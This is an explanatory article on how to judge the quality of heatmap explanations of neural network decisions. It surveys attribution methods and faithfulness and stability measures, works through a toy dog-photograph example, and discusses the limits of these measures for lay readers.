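# Measuring the quality of heatmap explanations so that non-experts can judge a neural network's decisions

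## Relevance maps and what can be good about them

A relevance map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, an image region or a word, a number for how much it contributed to one decision of a neural network. Software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap over the input, with warmer colours marking the parts that contributed more. Many papers call the map a saliency map or an attribution, and an attribution method is a procedure that computes one. The numbers often have a sign. In the text classifiers that *What is relevant in a text document?* examines, a word can count for a category, against it or not at all.

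A very small network shows what such a map should contain. Suppose it divides a photograph into four patches and computes a score for "dog" as 4·head + 2·body + 3·grass + 0·sky, where each patch is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn under an open sky, all four patches are present, so the score is 9. Multiplying each weight by the value of its patch gives the relevance map (4, 2, 3, 0), called map A here. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners debug linear models by inspecting the same products of coefficients and feature values. Real networks pass the input through many non-linear layers, so nobody can read the contributions off the weights, and an attribution method has to work them out another way.

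### Three ways to compute a map

One family of methods uses gradients. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one input changed by a tiny amount, and on its own it can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case of a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as an input grows from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is the whole reason for the score. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input (for images, usually a black picture), moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way:

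relevance of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline and F is the network's score. The relevances always sum to F(x) − F(x′). In the four-patch network the gradients are the same everywhere, so the method returns map A exactly.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines gradients with activations, the outputs of neurons inside the network. A convolutional network scans an image for patterns, and its last scanning layer produces one small grid for each learned pattern, with high values where the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the class score responds to each grid, averages that response into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, and software then enlarges it to the size of the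 image. The map contains only evidence in favour of the class, and its values do not add up to the class score.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), divides a network's output score among the input pixels. It starts at the output neuron and divides that neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed (its activation times the weight of the connection). It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values sum to the score, with positive values for evidence in favour and negative values for evidence against. In the example, the head supplied 4 of the 9 points, so it receives 4/9 of 9, which is 4, and the other patches also come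 out as in map A. The technique is still in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) includes AttnLRP, a version for transformers, among the methods it compares.

The remaining family of methods needs no access to the inside of the network, because these methods only change the input and record how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which greys out random sets of image regions, runs the network on each altered picture and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, giving more influence to pictures close to the original. The coefficients of the sum are the relevances. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the expected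 score, and averages over all possible orders. The averaging matters because in a non-linear network a feature may affect the score only when another is present.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) presents a still simpler method, which covers the image with many random masks and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible. On the four-patch network, if the masks keep each patch half the time, that average is 6.5 for the head, 6 for the grass, 5.5 for the body and 4.5 for the sky. The order agrees with map A. But the sky's 4.5 points come entirely from the average contribution of the other patches, so only the differences between RISE values are informative here. A reader could not guess this from the colours.

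"Removing" a feature means replacing it with something else, such as black, blur or noise, and this baseline value affects the map. For linear models, SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average in the data. If two thirds of the photographs contained grass, the grass in the example would receive 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1 point instead of 3, because the map would show how this photograph differs from an average one. Map A is the true map if an absent patch counts as 0.

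Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that all of them rely on assumptions like this and that authors should report these assumptions with the map. Their example multiplies two features, each equal to 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature half the credit if it starts from (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second feature if it starts from (1, 0), and neither answer is an error. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between maps for the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of method can therefore change the map a good deal.

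### Who reads the maps, and what they have to decide

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, sorts the people around a machine-learning system by what they need to know. For a program that rates loan applicants, creators build it, operators enter the data, executors act on the rating, decision-subjects are the applicants, and examiners check the program for discrimination and other breaches of the law. A heatmap can help most of them. An operator who sees an odd rating can check the high-relevance inputs for typing errors, and a creator can find parts of the input that the program doesn't need. Executors and examiners want to know why the program gave its answer. Zednik thinks a heatmap can help them only when the highlighted parts together look like something they recognise.

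Many executors and most decision-subjects are lay readers, meaning people without training in machine learning who must judge a decision with the help of the map. A lay reader may still be an expert in the subject of the decision, such as a radiologist judging a network's decision about an X-ray.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. The reader can therefore accept a decision, reject it, or distrust the system whatever it decided, which can be right even when the decision is correct. Zednik retells the old and probably apocryphal story of a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because the photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day. Officers should not have relied on that network, even though it classified those photographs correctly.

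Experiments often test only whether people accept or reject a network's decision. In *See What I Mean?* (2025), participants looked at heatmaps in several colour schemes and judged whether the AI's prediction was correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), one group saw predictions with heatmaps, six right and four wrong. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the right predictions and how often they recovered from the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong decision is called over-reliance. In such tests, participants score lower if they reject a correct prediction because they recognise that the network made it on bad grounds.

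### Two maps for one decision

In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) posed the problem of scoring heatmaps objectively, which to their knowledge nobody had raised before. They thought it wrong to judge a heatmap by comparing it with one's own idea of what mattered, because a heatmap shows what mattered to the classifier's decision and need not match human intuition or the object's outline. In their example of a handwritten 3, the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left explain why the network answered 3 and not 8 or 9. A map that marks the whole digit doesn't explain this, though it looks sensible. Their score measures how fast the network's output falls when one destroys the most relevant regions first.

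Petsiuk and colleagues make a similar argument about outlines that people draw around objects. If a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on, comparing its relevance map with the cow's outline would penalise the map for correctly highlighting the grass.

The dog photograph has the same difficulty. Suppose that a second attribution method produces map B for it:

| Patch | Points in the network's score | Map A | Map B |
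|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Body | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Grass | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Map B is false, although it looks better than map A. B places 8 of its 9 points on the dog, where A places 6, and most people would say they recognise a dog by its head and body. But B gives a point to the sky, which has no effect on the score, and none to the grass, which supplied a third of it. This network would give 3 points to an empty lawn and only 6 to the same dog on a beach, which a reader can work out from map A but not from map B. Real methods can produce maps with the same fault. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that visually appealing maps can fail to reflect the network's parameters.

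Both maps sum to 9, so their sums don't show which is better. Bach and colleagues point out that many maps satisfy the sum condition and that some of them make little sense. They construct a rule that satisfies it but gives every input the same sign as the final score, so that no input ever counts against a decision. A stricter condition from Sundararajan and colleagues rules out map B. It requires zero relevance for any input on which the function does not depend, and B gives the sky 1. But applying this condition to a particular map requires already knowing which inputs the network depends on, which is what people wanted the map to show.

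### Three separate questions

Discussions of heatmaps easily confuse three questions: whether the map is true to the network, whether the network decided on good grounds, and whether the reader can tell. In the example, these questions have different answers.

A heatmap can be true to a network whether the network is good or bad. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes this point about models in science. Two models can track a phenomenon equally well, one through the phenomenon's real structure and the other through a structure of its own. A faithful explanation describes each model correctly, but a scientist who takes it as a description of the phenomenon will be right only about the first model. People can also blame the network for an error in the heatmap. When a heatmap highlights the grass in an image, the network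 may have used the grass, or the attribution method may have put relevance in the wrong place. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that reliably separated these two cases, so they turned to axioms.

A map that correctly shows a network's grounds for a decision helps people judge whether those grounds are good for the task. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. Their Grad-CAM maps indicated that it relied on faces and hairstyles, and when they checked the search results, 78% of the pictures of doctors showed men and 93% of the pictures of nurses showed women. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The improvement is also some evidence that the maps were right.

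A relevance map that matches an object's outline more closely is not necessarily more faithful. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that tended to appear with a particular class. They then compared ways of training a network to rely on the clothing. Methods that pushed the network's relevance map towards the clothing's outline raised the agreement between the two by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Altering the training pictures, for example by showing only the clothing, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network rely more on the clothing where the shortcut could be separated from it. Neither approach reliably made the maps more faithful. The shortcuts were artificial,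 but this allowed Dembinsky and colleagues to check which evidence the networks were using.

A sensible reader of map A would accept the answer, since the picture does contain a dog, but distrust the system. To do so, the reader has to notice that the grass is nearly as warm in colour as the head and see why this matters for other photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a similar inference with a classifier they had deliberately spoiled by training it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As a result, it answered "wolf" whenever the background was snowy. Of 27 participants, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. These participants were graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and results with lay readers are more mixed.

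### Properties of a map

Faithfulness is how closely a map matches what the network used for this decision, and map A does best on this property. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that nobody can observe a network's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy with its own assumptions. Stability is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, for instance when the photograph becomes a little brighter.

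Other properties favour map B. Concentration is the share of relevance inside a marked region, usually the object, where B has 8 points and A has 6. Compactness is how strongly relevance is limited to a few features, wherever they lie. B has 8 points on its two strongest patches, and A has 7. Plausibility is how convincing people find a map or how close it is to their own reasons, and B would probably score higher here too.

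A map's usefulness is the measured gain in a person's performance on a task when they see the map, so it depends on the reader as well as the map. A designer can also show the reader a quality score, a number that describes the explanation itself, beside the map or instead of it. If that score measured concentration, map B would score higher.

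## Faithfulness to what the network used

Nobody can determine how much each part of the input contributed from a real network's weights alone, so researchers test heatmaps by experiment. They remove a part of the input that the map marks as relevant, run the network again and check whether its score falls as much as the map implies. Nearly all measures of faithfulness are versions of this experiment. Some test only whether the map ranks the parts correctly, while others also test the size of each relevance value.

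### Removing the most relevant parts first

Samek and colleagues turned the experiment into a single number. They destroy the regions of an image from most to least relevant and record the network's score f after each step. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, the drop after k steps is f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾). The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the mean drop over all L + 1 points of the curve, including the starting point, where the drop is zero:

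AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

The result is then averaged over many images, and a higher value is better. For the photograph of the dog, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Removed under map A | Score left | Drop | Removed under map B | Score left | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 9 | 0 | nothing | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | head | 5 | 4 | head | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | grass | 2 | 7 | body | 3 | 6 |
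| 3 | body | 0 | 9 | sky | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | sky | 0 | 9 | grass | 0 | 9 |
| Mean | | | 5.8 | | | 5.0 |

The highest possible score is 5.8, and a random order scores 4.5 on average. Map B beats chance because it correctly puts the head first. But AOPC ignores the sizes of the relevances, so a map that gave the head 100 points and left the other patches as they are in map A would also score 5.8.

Samek and colleagues applied the measure to 5,040 images from each of three collections. Each step overwrote a 9-by-9-pixel square with random colours, and 100 steps replaced about 16% of the picture. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Plain gradient maps came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random order. The network used there had been trained on a different collection, and Samek and colleagues suspect that gradients mean little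 on images unlike the training data. AOPC also rose with accuracy while a small network was learning, so a high value can come from a good network as well as from a good map. The measure is therefore safest for comparing maps of the same network.

A percentage of changed decisions is easier to explain to a lay reader than an area. In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) remove the whole region that a map marks as critical and count how often the network changes its decision or loses at least half its confidence. On 410 photographs, this happened in about 38% of cases for LIME, 44% for SHAP and 76% for GSInquire, the best of the four methods they tested. Their formula does not penalize marking too much, so a map that marked the entire photograph would score very well.

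### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures that many later papers use, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels starting with the most relevant and takes the area under the class probability curve, so a low value is good. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds pixels in the same order, so a high value is good. In the dog example, the insertion curve for map A has the values 0, 4, 7, 9 and 9, with a mean of 5.8, and the deletion curve has a mean of 3.2. For map B, the insertion mean is 5.0 and the deletion mean is 4.0. Insertion gives the same result as AOPC here because the network adds up its patches. In a real network the parts interact, and the two curves can lead to different conclusions.

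The two measures also fill in missing pixels differently. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a network can mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon, so inserting pixels can create evidence that was never in the picture. For insertion, they therefore start from a blurred picture, which reduces this problem by avoiding sharp edges. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

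Papers do not always compute these areas over the same range. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most follow the curve to the last pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. "Deletion" scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

A map's form also affects its score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, which would explain why RISE, with its smooth maps, does so well on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because deletion's early steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. In *NObSP* (2026), Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez test Grad-CAM-type maps by removing whole regions, because such maps were never precise to the pixel. They add that no measure is neutral between families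 of methods.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

For text, researchers often split the same idea into two questions about the words that the map ranks highest. Call this set of words r:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If r contains what the network used, removing it should lower the score a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only r should lower the score very little, so sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. The same calculation works for patches. Map A's top two patches, the head and the grass, give a comprehensiveness of 9 − 2 = 7 and a sufficiency of 9 − 7 = 2. Map B's top two, the head and the body, give 6 and 3.

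Either score can mislead on its own. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the network to call the review positive. A map that marks only "superb" has perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is zero because the network still calls the review positive when "superb" is removed. Both scores also depend on how many words r may contain, so researchers commonly average them over several sizes.

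### Comparing predicted and observed changes

The measures so far do not detect when a map has the right order but the wrong proportions. Whether the grass contributed a third of the score or a hundredth can matter to a reader.

Faithfulness correlation addresses part of this. The researcher removes many different sets of features, and for each set S adds up the relevances and records the actual drop in the score:

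faithfulness correlation = corr( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , f(x) − f(x without S) )

Here φᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If each S is a single patch, map A has a correlation of 1 and map B has a correlation of about 0.51. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, trace the version with sets of several features to earlier work by Ancona and colleagues, whose measure others call Sensitivity-N. Correlation does not depend on overall scale, so doubling every number in map A would leave its correlation at 1.

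Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error, which they call infidelity:

infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

I is a randomly chosen change to the input. The term I·φ multiplies the change in each feature by its relevance and adds up the results, which gives the drop that the map predicts. The other term is the drop that actually occurs, and E is the average over all the changes tried. A lower value is better. When a patch disappears in the dog example, its value goes from 1 to 0, so the predicted drop is simply its relevance:

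| Patch removed | Actual drop | Map A predicts | Squared error | Map B predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Body | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Grass | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | | | 0 | | 3 |

Three quarters of map B's error comes from the grass, which is the mistake a reader would most need to know about.

The result depends on which changes the researcher tries. If all four patches disappear at once, both maps predict a drop of 9, the score does drop by 9, and both have an infidelity of 0. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that when the only change is the full step to a baseline, every map with the correct sum is optimal. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and the Shapley value is optimal for a certain weighting of removals. Different attribution methods are therefore the most faithful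 by this measure for different kinds of change.

One can also directly compute the map with the lowest possible infidelity. Yeh and colleagues did so for the removal of random squares from images of handwritten digits. Their map had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for integrated gradients. They note that this was expected, because they had optimised the map for this test. Infidelity also has no fixed scale, so values from different image sets can't show which maps are better. For integrated gradients, it was 16.03 on one set of small colour photographs and 0.24 on larger ones.

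### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

All these measures share a weakness, which one can set out as an argument:

1. A faithfulness measure should show how much the network relied on a part of this input.
2. To find out, the researcher replaces that part and runs the network on the altered input.
3. The altered input, for instance a photograph full of black holes, resembles nothing in the training data.
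4. On such inputs a network can behave erratically, for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing content.

A drop in the score may therefore come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of anything the network used. The best map would still rank first if this strangeness lowered the score equally for every map, but there is no reason to expect that, because different maps remove pixels in different patterns. A gradient map often scatters its relevance over single pixels, so removing them leaves speckles, while removal by a Grad-CAM map cuts out one solid area.

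Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, tested the objection on a network whose workings they knew, because they had set all its weights by hand. It counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and names the most frequent colour, so they could say exactly which pixels mattered. They ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched these pixels, ranked them again by three removal measures, and compared the rankings. They did this for two versions of the network. One ignores colours it does not know, and the other reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ranked the methods correctly:

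| Removal measure | Network ignores unknown colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three measures got worse when the network reacted unpredictably, and insertion became useless. This supports the objection, but Zhang and colleagues chose how erratic the network would be, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained networks. Even without the problem of unfamiliar inputs (left-hand column), insertion agreed only moderately with the truth.

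### Retraining after removal

One way to address this is to train a new network on the altered images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker and colleagues, introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher computes a map for every image, replaces the pixels it marks as most relevant with a constant value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with such gaps, the gaps alone should not lower its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the missing pixels carried information about the class. When Hooker and colleagues used artificial data whose informative features they knew, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove those features.

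The method requires training many networks. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each attribution method and each level of removal. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each, which required training 120 networks. That was too many for ImageNet, the standard collection of large photographs, so the comparison used the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

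A more basic problem is that ROAR does not test the network that made the decision. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that it measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, because the accuracy is that of new networks. Suppose we remove the heads from all the photographs of dogs. A new network can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies, so its accuracy may hardly fall, even though the original network took 4 of its 9 points from the head. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

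This makes some results hard to interpret. In a ROAR test in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), integrated gradients and two other methods each chose which pixels to remove, and accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. The methods may have picked the wrong pixels, or they may have picked pixels that the original network did use but left enough neighbours for a new network to be just as accurate without them. The second explanation is plausible because, according to Yeh and colleagues, removing scattered pixels loses little information as long as the pixels around them remain.

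Smooth maps avoid this difficulty because they remove solid areas, and ROAR seems to give them better scores as a result. When the maps from the method proposed in the same 2021 paper were blurred, their ROAR result improved to the level of Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this bias towards blurry maps as persistent and finds it in ROAD as well. It is not always clear whether blurring makes a map more faithful or only improves its score. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging a gradient map over slightly altered copies of the input also lowers its infidelity, from 4.12 to 1.84 on one set of digits.

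### Filling the gaps less visibly

ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the original network instead of retraining it, and changes how removed pixels are filled in. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the network cannot easily detect the gap. This takes far less computation than retraining, and the result again applies to the network that made the decision. The filling also helps when the shape of the gap gives away the answer. If a map follows the outline of a dog, removing the relevant pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and retraining can make the problem worse because the network can learn to recognise the dog from the hole's shape.

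Filling a removed region from neighbouring pixels, however, brings back some of what the researcher wanted to remove. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blur for deletion for this reason. A perfect filling would be worse. If a dog's head were removed, the filling would put another head on the body, and the score would not fall at all. Sarpong and Commey describe the same choice formally. A researcher can replace missing features without regard to the rest of the input, which may produce impossible combinations, or draw them from what usually accompanies the remaining features. The second method requires a good model of the data and gives different relevances from the first whenever the features are related.

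So the baseline value affects the measures as well as the maps. Suppose again that two thirds of all photographs contain grass, and that a researcher replaces the grass with this average but still sets the other patches to 0. Removing the grass then lowers the network's score by only 1 point. The drops are 0, 4, 5, 7 and 7 for map A and 0, 4, 6, 6 and 7 for map B, so both maps have an AOPC of 4.6. If 80% of the photographs contained grass, the false map would have the higher AOPC.

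The measure is working correctly here, because with this filling the correct map would be (4, 2, 1, 0), which has an AOPC of 4.8. A faithfulness test scores a map fairly only if both use the same baseline value, and comparisons of many methods on one test can easily break this rule.

Nobody knows the right baseline value for a photograph, but Zhang and colleagues knew it for their hand-built network, where it was the dark grey of the background (20 on a scale from 0 to 255). Integrated gradients passed their test of faithfulness when it started from this grey and failed when it started from the usual black.

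### Maps trained to do well on the measure

The insertion and deletion measures were designed to judge maps computed in some other way. In October 2026, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presented Ra-NEM, which produces maps by optimising the insertion and deletion areas directly. Ra-NEM leaves the network it explains unchanged, whereas the earlier *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* used the two measures in training the predictor itself.

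Møller and colleagues attach a second network to the one being explained. It takes the original network's internal activations as input and produces a map of pixel relevance. In each training step, they draw a random number k, keep the k most relevant pixels and replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise. They run the original network on the result and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the class that the original network chose for the full image. Because k varies over the whole range, this training raises the average height of the insertion curve. Choosing the top k pixels is an all-or-nothing step without a useful gradient, so they add random noise to the relevances before choosing and use a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. They trained on 10,000 photographs. Once trained, the second network explains a new image in a single pass that takes milliseconds, while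 RISE took almost 13 seconds on average.

Møller and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 other photographs and four networks, and subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area to get one value. On average, Ra-NEM reached 0.494, RISE 0.422 and integrated gradients 0.374. Ra-NEM was the best of nine methods on three networks, but on the older VGG16 it came fifth with 0.395, well behind RISE with 0.532. Comparison with other papers is limited because, as Møller and colleagues write the formula, their deletion curve removes the least relevant pixels first and records how far the output has moved, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues start with the most relevant.

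For one of the networks, ConvNeXt, they also report how the value changes with the filling:

| Method | Noise for both curves | Zeros for both | Blur for both | Blur for insertion, zeros for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

Ra-NEM leads in every column, but blur cuts its value almost in half and leaves it only slightly ahead of RISE. Møller and colleagues conclude that the values are sensitive to the filling while the ranking looks stable. The ranking does hold across the first three columns, but in the last, the standard combination used for their main results, integrated gradients overtakes RISE. Two reasonable versions of the same measure therefore rank those two methods in opposite orders.

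### What a high value proves once it is the target

Good results on insertion and deletion are evidence that a method found what the network used, provided the map was computed without regard to those measures. Ra-NEM's maps are trained for them, so its good results mainly show that the training worked. They also show that, for most values of k, the pixels Ra-NEM ranks highest are enough to keep the network at its original answer when the rest are blurred or blank. They are weaker evidence that the network relied on these pixels in the original photograph, because training could also find pixels that happen to trigger the class against an artificial background, like the oval that becomes a balloon.

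This danger is plausible because Ra-NEM chooses pixels independently. Petsiuk and colleagues built RISE with large, soft-edged masks because hiding pixels independently can change a network's output sharply for no good reason.

Møller and colleagues provide some evidence against this objection. The second network does not test fillings on the image it is explaining, so it cannot search for tricks that work on that image alone. Training with only one kind of filling hardly changed the final value, which stayed between 0.450 and 0.468. On ResNet50, the share of the image that had to be removed before the decision changed was 17% for Ra-NEM and 24% for RISE. But all of these checks run the network on altered images, so they share the weakness that the objection describes. A test on a network with known workings, like that of Zhang and colleagues, would be more convincing, but Møller and colleagues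 did not include one.

In the maps of Møller and colleagues, only the order of the relevances has meaning, so a reader who sees the grass half as bright as the head cannot conclude that it mattered half as much. A perfect order may not even exist. Suppose a network gives 2 points for a collar and 5 points for two ears together, but nothing for one ear. The best single patch is the collar and the best pair is the two ears, so no ranking is right for both sizes. Møller and colleagues prove that their target yields the best set of pixels at every size only if such cases do not occur, a condition they admit is unrealistic for many networks. A good value also does not make a map readable. They note that integrated gradients did well on a transformer network with maps that offer little to end users.

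### What a map cannot tell about the network's behaviour

Faithfulness measures test what happens when part of the input is removed, but people often want to learn from a map how the network would respond if a feature changed a little. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may ask whether a network reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that people cannot reliably answer such questions with a large group of maps.

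Their theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties, which they call completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the relevances add up to the difference between the network's score for the input and its average score for the baseline. Linearity means that if the network adds up separate functions of each feature, the relevance of a feature depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of small changes in question, as a black image normally does, and that the network could be any function in a rich enough class, such as ordinary neural networks of moderate size.

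A case with a single feature shows why the maps fail. Let the feature be income, with a baseline of 0 and an applicant whose income is 5. Three networks give the following scores, with straight lines in between:

| Network | Score at income 0 | At 3 | At 5 | Relevance of income | Effect of a small rise in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | score rises |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | score falls |
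| R | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | score falls |

Each line continues in the same direction beyond 5. Under completeness, the relevance equals the score at 5 minus the score at 0. P and Q therefore have the same relevance, although more income helps the applicant in one and hurts in the other. In R the relevance is zero, even though the score changes with income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can always build such pairs. A network can behave in any way near the input and still have any relevance, because its behaviour further away can make up the difference.

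Readers of heatmaps cannot infer from positive relevance that more of the feature would raise the score, or from zero relevance that the network ignores the feature, though they commonly make both inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues found the second inference in a study of clinical trials that concluded, from Shapley values near zero, that certain criteria for admitting patients had no effect on the outcome.

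In formal terms, take any rule that decides between two possible behaviours of the network by looking only at the map. Its specificity is the rate of correct answers it can guarantee when the first behaviour is the true one, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

and tossing a coin already achieves 1. These are guarantees for the worst case, so the theorem leaves open that a map might do well on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at typical cases too. For one very simple family of functions they prove that the sign of the relevance is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used maps to predict the effect of small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME did much better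 on some tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

The image results need some caution because the experiment changed one pixel at a time, whereas people reading a heatmap look at regions and rarely care about a single pixel. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility for much simpler functions with only one group of correlated features, but also a positive result for methods that assign relevance to whole groups.

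The theorem does not cover linear networks such as the one in the dog example, where the map does predict the effect of every change. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem does not apply to Grad-CAM maps, because they do not add up to the score, but this does not guarantee that they are reliable. A SHAP map can still correctly account for how the score differs from the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat that account as a forecast of what a change would do.

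Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: decide exactly what one wants to know, then change the input many times and watch the output. If the score cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials detect a reaction of size ε to changes of up to δ in one feature with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a reaction of 1% and changes of up to 5%, five trials give a detection rate of 92%. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 runs of the network for a detection rate above 90% without false alarms.

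## Stability under changes to the input and the network

Faithfulness tests compare a heatmap with the network's behaviour, but researchers also compare heatmaps with one another. People expect two nearly identical photographs with nearly the same score to produce nearly the same heatmap, and they expect the heatmap to change if the network is replaced with a different one. However, a heatmap that fails the first test can still be exactly right, and noise alone can be enough to pass the second.

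### Why similar inputs should have similar maps

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave two reasons why explanations should be stable. An explanation that holds for only one exact input is of little use, so it should stay roughly the same for nearby inputs. People also want to predict what the network will do with similar inputs, and they can't if the explanation no longer applies to those inputs. Yeh and colleagues add that people may come to distrust explanations that differ after minor changes. If a bank rejects two applicants whose incomes differ by one euro, and the heatmap marks debt as the main reason for one and age for the other, a lay reader would reasonably suspect that at least one of the maps is wrong.

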